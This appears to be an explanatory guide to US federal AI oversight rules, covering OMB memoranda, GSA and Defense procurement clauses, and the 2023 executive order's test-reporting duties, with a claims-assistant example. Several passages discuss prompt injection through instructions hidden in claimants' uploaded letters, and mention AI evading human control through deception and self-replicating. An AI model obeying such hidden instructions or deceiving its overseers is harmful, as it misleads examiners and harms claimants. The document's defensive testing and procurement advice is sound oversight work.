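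A useful review would challenge the choice of test cases and recalculate some of the figures, not just approve the document's format. At the Labor Department, the Chief AI Officer's staff normally audit each use, but Kuppa arranges for an outside party to do it when those staff helped build the tool. Some agencies have put a tool into use before finishing the review. In FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, a NASA spokesperson said that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete and the monitoring protocols were still in development.

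OMB wants officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept risk, preferably those accountable for what the tool is supposed to achieve. There is a good case for this, since the head of a claims office, for example, understands how a missed diagnosis affects a claimant and will have to deal with the complaints. But the same person may have a backlog to clear and a strong reason to want the tool. An acquisition guide from the Department of the Interior (2026) adds to that pressure by suggesting that agencies explore rewards, such as recognition and bonuses, for "responsible risk acceptance tied to acceleration". It is unclear whether officials who responsibly refuse a risk would also qualify.

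Canada does the opposite, as Friedler and Selbst describe. Its agencies fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score, and riskier uses need approval from the head of the department or, at the highest risk level, the Treasury Board, which is roughly Canada's OMB. The Labor Department stays closer to OMB's approach but requires sign-off from both the office concerned and the Chief AI Officer. A signature means little unless the document lists the remaining risks. For the fraud detector, the document should include the 490 wrong flags.

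### Monitoring

M-25-21 requires testing and periodic human review after deployment. Agencies must design this monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system, its data or the way people use it. For example, the claims assistant might work well until the agency redesigns its medical form, and then start missing the box for current medication.

A common mistake is to check only the cases the tool selects. If investigators look only at the fraud detector's 670 flags, they will find the 490 errors but not the 20 frauds it missed. They also need to check a random sample of the 9,330 claims it passed. A sample of 300 would contain none of the 20 frauds more than half the time. By the rule of three, a sample of that size with no frauds would still be consistent with as many as 93 missed frauds.

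An agency that monitors a tool well keeps dated samples, results, the limits it set in advance and a note of what it did when the tool exceeded them. A log showing only that the service was online 99.9 per cent of the time contains none of this.

An agency can lose the AI outputs behind its decisions unless someone chooses to keep them. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record, though relying on its output in a decision may. Even then, the output may be an "intermediary" record, which the agency can destroy once it has created the next document. A benefits agency that discards each AI summary after issuing the decision will have trouble finding out later how often the summaries were wrong.

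### Training, oversight and the fail-safe

Agencies must give operators periodic training on the specific system and how their office uses it, and must also assess them. A general online course on AI wouldn't meet this requirement. The best training material is usually the errors the tool made in testing. Fraud investigators should know that about three in four flags are wrong, because those who assume most flags are right will read an innocent person's file more suspiciously. An exercise with some planted errors would show whether the training worked, whereas attendance lists show only that it took place.

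Human oversight fails when the person has the authority to overrule the tool but lacks the time, information or confidence to do so. The agency can check for this in its records of how often staff disagree with the tool. If investigators uphold 600 of the fraud detector's 670 flags when only 180 are correct, they are approving its outputs without properly checking them. Homeland Security's September 2026 directive requires human oversight for high-impact uses. MeriTalk notes that the previous version also covered AI used for significant or final decisions, so it now matters more whether the department classifies a use as high-impact.

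A *fail-safe* limits the damage when something goes wrong. For the fraud detector, it could be a rule that payments continue until an investigator confirms the suspicion, or an automatic return to manual selection if the number of flags suddenly doubles. Vought recognized that human approval isn't always feasible, as when a safety mechanism has to act immediately to prevent harm. The agency still has to decide who oversees such a mechanism and who is accountable for it. It should also test the fail-safe, because a return to manual work may fail if nobody remembers how to do it.

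### Appeals and public feedback

People affected by an AI-enabled decision must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. An agency may adapt an existing appeals process, which makes sense for disability benefits. But that process may not be enough if the appeals officer reads the same faulty summary as the first examiner. The officer should work from the original documents and have access to the tool's output.

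Claimants may also not know that there is any use of AI to contest. Friedler and Selbst point out that M-25-21 dropped M-24-10's requirements to notify people negatively affected by an AI-enabled decision and to maintain ways for people to opt out. Other laws may still require the agency to give reasons for refusing a benefit, but those reasons needn't mention the summary.

To show that its appeal process works, an agency needs the text of its decision letters and a log of appeals, their outcomes and how long each took. A small number of appeals is poor evidence that decisions are accurate, since many people with good grounds never appeal. FedScoop found that the State Department's inventory had no information on an appeal process for two high-impact uses.

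Vought suggested that agencies gather feedback by watching people use the system, publishing requests for comment, surveying people after a transaction or holding public meetings. Agencies may need OMB's clearance for some surveys under the Paperwork Reduction Act, so they should ask early. The feedback is supposed to inform decisions about the tool, and an agency can best show that it does by listing what people reported and what the agency changed. The most common failure is collecting feedback that nobody reads. Another is asking only the examiners, who may like a faster tool for reasons that claimants don't share.

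### When the vendor updates the model

Within months, the vendor may replace the version that the agency tested. M-25-21 defines a *significant modification* as an update to the AI, or to the context in which an agency uses it, that meaningfully alters the AI's impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The agency must describe in its impact assessment how it will reassess the AI after such a modification.

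An agency often can't tell whether an update is significant without testing it. The vendor may describe a new model as an improvement, and it may be one on average. But if the old version summarized 285 of 300 test claims correctly and the new one summarizes 288, the new version could have fixed twelve old errors and introduced nine others, all in handwritten letters. The agency would see this only by comparing the two versions claim by claim.

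It makes sense for an agency to keep a fixed set of test claims and rerun it whenever the vendor announces a change, and at regular intervals in case the vendor makes one unannounced. The agency should add new claims each time to guard against overfitting. It also has to know when the vendor updates the system. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, GSA's new contract clause requires contractors to report material changes and lets the government run its own automated assessments of language models.

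A change of use can matter as much as a change of software. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that one part of the Department of Homeland Security will adopt a model that another part tested for a different mission. OMB's definition covers a significant change of context, scope or purpose. OMB also encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with substantially similar risks, but what counts as closely related is open to argument. If the old test cases wouldn't represent the new office's work, the agency should test again.

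### Waivers

A Chief AI Officer, in coordination with other relevant officials, may waive one or more of the minimum practices for a specific AI application or component. The officer may do so only if following the practice would, on balance, put people's safety or rights in more danger than skipping it, or would hold up the agency's essential work to an unacceptable degree. After an earthquake, for example, an agency might waive the independent review of a tool that locates damaged buildings, because waiting for the review could delay rescues.

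The officer must personally make the decision to waive testing, put it in writing, and base it on a risk assessment of that system in its context. Saving money or meeting a launch date alone doesn't justify a waiver. A vendor's refusal to share its test results would also be a weak reason, since the agency can still query the product.

The officer must report the scope, justification and evidence for a waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking it. The officer must also certify every year that the waiver remains valid and reassess it if conditions change significantly. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it. If the agency withholds a use from the public inventory, it must still publish how many such uses have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each.

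Agencies can add their own checks. Under the earlier memorandum, GSA's *AI compliance plan* (2025) required a formal request to the agency's AI Governance Board and approval from both the board and the Chief AI Officer. M-25-21 requires coordination but no second approval. FedScoop found that the Energy Department had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos, although the department had classified the tool as not high-impact and so didn't need a waiver.

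Homeland Security's power to waive its own AI directive is separate from its power to waive OMB's minimum practices. FedScoop reports Bowman's objection that the department's officer can lift a prohibition in the directive with no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. That is a serious weakness in the rules the department adds to OMB's. To waive an OMB minimum practice, however, the officer still has to meet OMB's grounds and report the decision.

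### Stopping a use that does not comply

If a high-impact use doesn't comply with the minimum practices and has no waiver, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This duty covers only the AI function, so the disability agency could switch off the summaries and keep its claims database running. HHS planned to stop using any tool that missed the April 2026 deadline until it complied. Its Chief AI Officer would decide in each case whether to grant a waiver, pause the tool or halt it.

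Vought also required agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that isn't performing at an appropriate level, and to stop using it if they can't properly mitigate the risk, even if the paperwork is complete. OMB didn't define an appropriate level, so the agency needs to set one before launch and name the official who can order it to stop using the tool.

An AI tool becomes harder to turn off as an office comes to depend on it. If the disability agency cuts a third of its examiners because the assistant's summaries save time, turning the assistant off could leave claimants waiting months longer, so managers would have a strong reason to keep using it even if it were faulty. The impact assessment should therefore describe how the office would handle its claims without the assistant, and how many trained examiners it would need to keep to do so.

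## What a contract can require a vendor to disclose

The disability agency can learn a lot about how the claims assistant handles claims by querying it, but it has to ask for the developer's own test results. A vendor generally has to provide them only if the contract requires it. The agency has the most leverage before it signs, when the vendor still wants the sale and a competitor may be willing to disclose more.

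OMB has issued two memoranda on what agencies should put in AI contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA) has written a standard clause, and the Defense Department has written templates for its own buyers. If an agency leaves one of OMB's requirements out of a contract, it may be unable to enforce that requirement against the vendor.

### M-25-22 and the right to test

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025, and to older ones that they renew or extend after that date. It doesn't cover intelligence agencies, national security systems or common commercial products with embedded AI. To apply the last exception, an agency asks whether the product is widely available to the public and has substantial purposes other than AI. A word processor that corrects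 spelling is exempt, but one that people use mainly for its AI probably isn't.

Before inviting bids, the agency must judge, as far as it can, whether its use is likely to be high-impact. (A footnote paraphrases the definition as AI that is "the primary basis" for a decision, which is narrower than "a principal basis" in M-25-21. The footnote also gives the term its M-25-21 meaning, so the agency should use that wording.) When practicable, it must tell bidders that the use is high-impact. It must also tell them what documentation they will have to supply, such as, in OMB's example, enough descriptive information to complete the impact assessment. This is probably the memorandum's most useful provision for an agency that wants safety information, because the assessment covers the model's data, capabilities and possible harms, and the agency can't find out much of that by itself.

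The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every three or six months, and the vendor must provide the access and time the agency needs. The agency must use test data it has defined, and the vendor shouldn't have access to those data. If the vendor runs the tests instead, the agency must supervise closely and, if practicable, require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, not just an accuracy score.

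The contract must also describe the vendor's own testing procedures, and it must not stop the agency from sharing those procedures or their results internally. So a vendor can't require the procurement office to keep test results from the claims office. But OMB doesn't expressly require the vendor to provide the results of every test it has run, and the vendor may not have the right to share the developer's tests.

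Other useful terms are optional. OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one falls short. It asks agencies only to consider requiring vendors to give notice of new AI features.

### M-26-04 and the documents behind a language model

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, December 2025) is the guidance on buying large language models. It implements the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set out two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it shouldn't manipulate its answers in favor of ideological dogmas.

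Agencies must include terms on these principles whenever they invite bids for a language model, whatever its intended use. Where practicable, they should also add the terms to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them. Models under a free, open-source license are exempt, although agencies should still check them before use.

Each time, the agency must request at least four things from the vendor:

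- an acceptable use policy, usually written by the developer, that distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which often summarizes the training process, known risks and mitigations, and benchmark scores (few vendors have all three kinds)
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be a general inbox

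The large developers already publish most of this, so the minimum request may not tell the agency much that it couldn't have downloaded.

The agency may ask for more if its planned use warrants it, which OMB suggests may be the case for models serving the public. The longer list includes training steps that affect factual accuracy, the standing instructions to the model, the kinds of output that filters block, and red-teaming for bias. It also includes the methods and results of the vendor's bias evaluations, and benchmark scores for honesty and for accuracy on ambiguous questions. The agency can also ask what training took place abroad and whether anyone modified the model to comply with foreign regulations.

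OMB tells agencies to label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment. This label supports terminating the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Hickok (2026), writing for the law and policy site Lawfare, criticizes the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The criticism of self-evaluation matters most for an agency that accepts the vendor's bias scores without doing its own testing.

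### Why agencies should not demand the weights

OMB advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, compelling vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. It gives no reasons, but security is a good one. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without paying and can try to strip out its safeguards, so an agency with a copy would be an attractive target for thieves. A benefits agency would also learn little from a large model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Nobody can tell by reading them whether the model obeys instructions hidden in a letter. The agency would have to run the model and test it, which it can mostly do through the vendor's service.

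"Sensitive technical data" is a vague term, and a vendor might argue that it covers red-team results. The agency can point out that OMB lists red-teaming and evaluation results among the things agencies may request. OMB also says that agencies should seek enough information to assess how the vendor manages risk. The agency can usually judge this from the number of attacks tried, how many succeeded and what the developer fixed, without seeing the model's weights or the exact text of a working attack.

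### How much these documents reveal about safety

OMB designed the M-26-04 disclosures to show whether a model is truthful and neutral, but some of them also help in judging safety. A claims assistant that points out when two medical reports conflict is less likely to mislead an examiner, so benchmark scores on ambiguous questions are relevant to a benefits agency. A product's standing instructions and filters partly determine how it behaves under attack. A good system card may cover dangerous capabilities and safeguards as well as accuracy.

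But a vendor could answer every question in the memorandum and leave out serious safety problems. OMB describes red-teaming only as a way to protect against bias, so a vendor could supply its bias results and never mention that hidden text in an uploaded document can take control of the model. The lists don't specifically cover dangerous capabilities, data leaks or past incidents. OMB says requests beyond the minimum should focus on actions directly relevant to the two principles, so a vendor could reasonably object to a question about hidden instructions if the agency relied on M-26-04 alone.

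For a high-impact use, the agency can rely on M-25-22 instead, since the information it needs for an impact assessment isn't limited to truthfulness and neutrality. Under a footnote in M-26-04, agencies may also use the disclosures more broadly when they compare offers, as long as the invitation to bid includes relevant evaluation factors. The disability agency could therefore announce that it will score bidders on evidence that their systems resist hidden instructions. Because it has to announce this in advance, the people who understand the safety risks need to help write the invitation.

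### When the vendor did not train the model

In August 2025, GSA added products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of pre-negotiated contracts that other agencies can use. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had been offering their models to agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services while they waited for federal security accreditation. An agency might get the same model from its developer, a cloud company, a reseller or a software firm that has built it into a claims product.

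These sellers don't all have the same information. OMB acknowledges in M-26-04 that when an agency buys through a third party, what it can learn depends on how willing the developer is to collaborate through that party. A reseller can pass on a public system card, but not a confidential red-team report it has never seen. If the reseller promises the report in a contract anyway, the agency may have a claim for breach of contract but still not get the report.

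The developer's results may not be enough either. If the vendor has added its own instructions, filters or further training, its product may behave differently from the model the developer tested, so the agency also needs the vendor's evidence about the product. OMB includes such changes in its longer list of disclosures.

An agency should ask each bidder who trained the model and what the developer has agreed to share. It can also ask for a written commitment from the developer before it awards the contract. If the developer doesn't want a reseller to see its test results, since the two may compete in other markets, the developer could send them directly to the agency under a confidentiality agreement.

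### GSA's clause, from first draft to final text

GSA has tried to address some of these problems with a standard clause. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and applied to all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Mondaq's *AI For Government* points out that GSA didn't explain what that meant. According to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs*, the draft would have required contractors to disclose how they trained their models and what the systems' limitations were. The draft would also have given the government a license to use the AI for any lawful purpose.

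The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents government suppliers, wanted GSA to exempt everyday office tools and custom tools that only assist a contractor's work from the clause. The clause would then have covered only AI that makes decisions or directly produces what the government is buying.

GSA published a narrower draft on 17 June. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* lists new protections for contractors, including a trade-secret exception to the documentation duties and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause. GSA also dropped a rule that an AI system couldn't refuse a task because of its provider's own policies, as the law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*.

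The June draft still drew more than 75 comments, many of them about who should be responsible for a model. Nvidia said the draft put duties on publishers of open models who couldn't comply and might never receive government data. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold the platform responsible for models it doesn't control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) also quotes the Coalition's complaint that contractors can't guarantee a model's neutrality or compel a developer to reveal its intermediate steps. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed several of the June revisions but asked for the rule to be phased in.

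Nvidia and Palantir each made a reasonable argument about their own position. But if GSA had accepted both arguments in full, an agency using an open model on another company's platform would have had no one to hold responsible for the model.

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", which lets GSA use the clause now and go through formal rulemaking later. The main changes were:

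| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Any contract for AI capabilities | Contracts where a language model processes government data | Purchases where a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Foreign components | Banned | Preference for models that US companies develop and run | Preference for systems that companies develop and run in the United States |
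| Duties passed to suppliers | Contractor answers for its AI suppliers | Separate clauses for four supply-chain roles | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Neutrality | Ban on partisan or ideological judgments | Detailed duties on truthfulness and neutrality | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity |

Industry didn't get everything it wanted. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* notes that the clause still overrides contractors' commercial agreements. A vendor's standard ban on probing the model for weaknesses, for example, shouldn't prevent an assessment that the clause allows. BSA, a software industry group, asked GSA to drop a duty to disclose changes made to comply with foreign regulations, but GSA kept it. BSA also wanted the government to use widely available evaluation methods. Under the final text, as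 FedScoop quotes it, the government can run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". It can also suspend use of the model at any time. In the June draft, a suspension lasted only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problems.

### What the GSA clause makes a contractor disclose

The final clause helps most with changes to a model after purchase. The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) sets out most of the deadlines. A contractor must give 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as replacing the model. If the model's provider announces that it will retire a version, the contractor has five business days to pass that on. It has seven days to report a change that materially weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or degrades performance. It must report a material violation of the clause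 within 72 hours of learning of it. With 30 days' notice, the disability agency could rerun its fixed set of test claims before a new model reached its examiners, if the vendor gave it early access.

MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that if the claims assistant retrieves documents or works in several steps, the contractor must also give the agency access to a summary of the steps the system recorded, but need not explain the model's internal reasoning. The summary might show which attachments the assistant opened, which would help explain why it missed a diagnosis.

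Contractors must still provide documentation and testing methods relating to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that she supports testing for bias but objects to the government also reserving the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a term the clause leaves unclear.

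Neither MeriTalk nor the Legal 500 mentions a duty to hand over a developer's red-team results or capability tests. GSA settled the dispute over suppliers in a way that makes this information harder to get. Nvidia had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause largely takes that approach. This makes sense for data security, since a company that never receives a claim file can't leak it. But the developer has the safety test results whether or not it handles any claims. If a cloud company hosts the model and the developer never sees the agency's data, the contractor may not have to pass any of the clause's duties on to the developer.

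The Legal 500 advises contractors to write information-sharing duties into their agreements with suppliers. Contractors have a reason to do this because they remain responsible under the clause even when they don't control the model. An agency can ask to see those terms before it awards the contract.

The clause covers purchases that GSA's contracting offices run, including the schedule contracts that other agencies use. GSA planned to add it to the schedule in an update on 6 November, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). An agency that runs its own purchase doesn't have to use the clause, but it could copy the notice deadlines.

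### The Defense Department's templates

The Defense Department issued guidance on 20 October to implement M-26-04. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the office responsible for the department's contracting policy sent it to acquisition leaders. The Vanguard USA describes three templates: a form for choosing which disclosures a purchase needs, standard wording for the invitation to bid, and wording for the contract. Neither the guidance as reported nor M-26-04 mentions the department's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which the company is challenging in court.

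The templates mostly repeat OMB's two levels of documentation. According to MeriTalk, they also give a contractor 15 business days to respond after the department sends written notice that an output appears to violate the principles. The guidance also requires subcontractors that help provide the AI to comply, and it treats the requirements as material, so the department has grounds to act if a contractor refuses to correct a violation.

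Fifteen business days is a long time to wait for a reply about a system in daily use. An office that handles 40,000 claims a year would process about 2,300 more in that time, and the reply may not include a fix. The procedure also covers only truthfulness and neutrality. An invented diagnosis would clearly qualify as an untruthful output, but a leak of one claimant's records to another might not, because the records could be accurate. A buyer who wants answers about leaks or attacks would have to add those topics to the template.

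Officials may tailor the wording to a purchase's complexity and risk. Lyskawa (2026) warns in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that officials could apply the broad language unevenly and that it could deter smaller contractors. A small firm building on someone else's model may have to spend weeks getting documents that a large developer already has. Buyers can reduce this burden by asking only for information that could change their decision.

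### A worked request for the claims assistant

Suppose the disability agency is buying its assistant through GSA's schedule. The vendor is a small software firm, another company developed the model, and a cloud company hosts it. The agency states in its invitation that the use is high-impact, that it will score the answers, and that it will write the important ones into the contract as material requirements. Its request might look like this:

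| What to ask for | From whom | Why | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's name and version, its host, and every instruction, filter or training step the vendor added | Vendor | The developer's results may not apply to a modified product | Reject the bid, because the agency can't tell what it would be buying |
| The system card and acceptable use policy for that version | Developer, through the vendor | They show known risks and whether the developer allows this use | Use the public versions; if there are none, prefer a better-documented model |
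| Results of tests with instructions hidden in documents, including the attacks that worked | Developer for the model, vendor for the product | Claimants will upload their own letters | Offer confidentiality, run more attacks, and keep claimants' uploads out of the tool in the meantime |
| Error rates on handwritten, scanned and translated files, with test cases and scoring rules | Vendor | A missed diagnosis could cost someone a benefit | Disregard the vendor's accuracy claims and test on the agency's own files |
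| A summary of the training data and its known gaps | Developer, through the vendor | The impact assessment has to cover it | Record the gap and test more on the groups it might affect |
| Serious failures in similar uses, and the fixes | Vendor and developer | They suggest what to test and monitor | Ask the vendor's other customers |
| Early access to each new version | Vendor, with a matching promise from the developer or host | An update can make the old test results misleading | Negotiate a right to stay on the old version until testing is complete |
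| Access for regular tests on data the vendor can't see | Vendor | M-25-22 requires the agency to secure this | Don't sign |

An agency would learn more by asking how many hidden-instruction attacks the developer tried on this version of the model, how many changed its output, which still work, and when the developer last ran the test. If the agency asks only "Is your model secure against hidden instructions?", it will probably get general reassurance. "We haven't tested this" is a useful answer, and the form should make it easy to give.

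The request leaves out the weights, the training code and detailed results on, say, chemical weapons, because a claims office has no use for them. The agency could also ask whether a government or outside evaluator has examined the model, and ask to see the report. It will still have to judge how far to trust what it receives.

If the vendor doesn't have the developer's results, the agency can ask the vendor for a letter from the developer saying what it will share and with whom. If the developer has the results but considers them secret, the agency can offer to read them under supervision or accept a version that omits the attack text but keeps the numbers.

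If the developer still refuses, the agency has to decide whether its own tests can replace the developer's results. They largely can for error rates on scanned files, but only partly for hidden instructions, because a claimant may think of an attack that the testers didn't. The agency could then choose another bidder, or limit the assistant to reports from its own medical examiners, which claimants can't easily tamper with. If it goes ahead without the results, it should record the refusal in the impact assessment.

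If the vendor refuses to make a disclosure that the signed contract requires, the agency can send written notice with a deadline. For a tool in daily use, that deadline should be shorter than the Defense Department's 15 business days. The agency can suspend the assistant under the GSA clause while it waits. If the vendor still doesn't comply, the agency may have grounds to terminate for default. It can also decline to extend the contract, which may be the more persuasive threat for a small vendor that depends on the renewal.

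## The 2023 order that made developers report test results, and its repeal

If a developer refuses to show the disability agency its test results, the agency can buy from another developer or do without the results. The federal government had a stronger option for almost fifteen months, while President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was in force. The order directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests, whether or not they sold anything to the government.

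### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) applied to companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. The order defined these as models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and worked in many contexts. They also had to be models that could perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

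Companies had to keep the government informed about:

- current and planned training, including the physical and digital security around it
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to reduce the risks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on four subjects: making biological weapons easier for non-state actors to obtain, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests had no results to report during that time. Section 4.2 did not give Commerce the power to block or delay a model's release.

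The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. This requirement could apply to a cloud company that rented out machines but trained no models itself, and it could alert the government to a large training run before it began.

The order also required Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their servers. That part relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and covered customers' identities and training runs rather than safety tests.

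### The thresholds, and how to estimate them

Developers can estimate how much computing a model's training will take before there is a model to test for dangerous abilities. The White House therefore set interim thresholds in computing operations, to apply until Commerce defined its own. Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

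A common estimate of the operations needed for training is:

6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces into which software splits text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Here is the estimate for three invented models:

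| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Threshold | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 10^26 | No |
| General | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 10^26 | Yes |
| Biological | 20 billion | 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 10^23 | Yes |

The result depends on what the developer counts. Commerce later specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. A developer that counted the pair as one would get 6 × 10^25 for the trillion-parameter model and wrongly conclude that it had nothing to report. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula should include only that fraction. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters per token, its total would fall to 1.2 × 10^25, well below the reporting threshold.

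The threshold measures the computation used in training, which is only a rough guide to danger. The 400-billion-parameter model would not have to be reported even if its developer's own tests showed that it could help someone make a weapon. But a company can apply the threshold before training starts, without arguing about what the model might do.

The interim threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data center with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Real training runs don't reach the theoretical maximum. At a third of that speed, it would take about five weeks.

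### The survey and the proposed rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began by issuing a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review quoted the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, as saying that companies would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model". Her description was broader than the order, which would have excluded most new language models because they were too small.

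BIS then proposed to make the reporting permanent. Its draft rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, would have required a company to email BIS each quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring or building a large cluster, or planning to do either within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to resubmit any incomplete answers. If BIS needed something clarified, the company would have seven days to respond and could ask for more time.

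A developer planning to start training the trillion-parameter model in September would have to notify BIS by 15 April. If BIS sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would be due on 31 May, more than three months before training began. The developer could report red-team results only once there was a model to test. It would have to keep notifying BIS every quarter and, even after it stopped all such work, confirm each quarter for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

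The questions had to cover the three subjects in the order, but BIS could also ask for other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2024) considered this flexibility one of the rule's main strengths. Companies that share information voluntarily can decide what to share and when, but under the rule BIS would decide, and a company that refused could face civil or criminal penalties.

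BIS proposed to raise the networking speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and to drop the condition that the machines be in one data center, so a company couldn't avoid reporting by splitting a fast cluster between two buildings. It left biological models to a separate survey. The order's main threshold had counted all the computing used to train a model, whereas the draft rule referred to a training *run* above 10^26 operations. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training and 4 × 10^25 to refine it would have exceeded the order's threshold, but could have argued that neither run exceeded the rule's.

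Few companies would have had to report. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters in September 2024, and noted that the threshold for models was higher than the computing used to train "all or virtually all" models then in use. It expected reporting to take the companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to mandatory reporting itself. Anthropic asked for reports every six months instead of every three, more time to answer questions and secure handling of the answers, according to Bullock. OpenAI wanted BIS to request only standardized information relevant to national security.

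Very little is public about what the government received. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) confirms that companies had reported red-team results, training plans and large clusters. It doesn't name the companies, say how many there were or describe any results. The statute behind the survey makes the answers confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reports revealed a danger the government didn't already know about, or whether anyone at Commerce acted on them.

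### Whether a defense-supply law could support the duty

Biden imposed this duty under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to secure military supplies. Section 705 lets the president obtain, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", information that is necessary or appropriate for administering the act. The section specifically covers information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. A 2012 order had delegated this power to Commerce.

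Critics objected that Congress had written the act to supply the country in emergencies, but Biden was using it to regulate a civilian technology in peacetime. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, raised this objection with Raimondo at a budget hearing in June 2024. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) complains that she cited other uses of the act, such as for semiconductors, instead of defending this one. The foundation, a libertarian group, also made Obernolte's argument in its comment on the draft rule. President George H. W. Bush had raised a similar objection in 1992, when he said that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses.

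Past use of section 705 also partly supported the critics. As Bullock acknowledges, the government had mostly used it for one-off surveys that ended in a report on a particular industry. One of them, in 1994, was about artificial intelligence. The draft rule, by contrast, had no end date, and BIS intended to use the answers for policy decisions as they arose.

Bullock replies that the statute contains no such limits. It does not require a survey to be a single event, and Congress has widened its definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the act for purposes far from weapons production, including sending natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. He considers the critics' case reasonable as policy but weak as law. Section 705 also supports his reading, because it lets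 the president require companies to keep records as well as answer questions. That power would be of little use if the statute allowed only one-off surveys.

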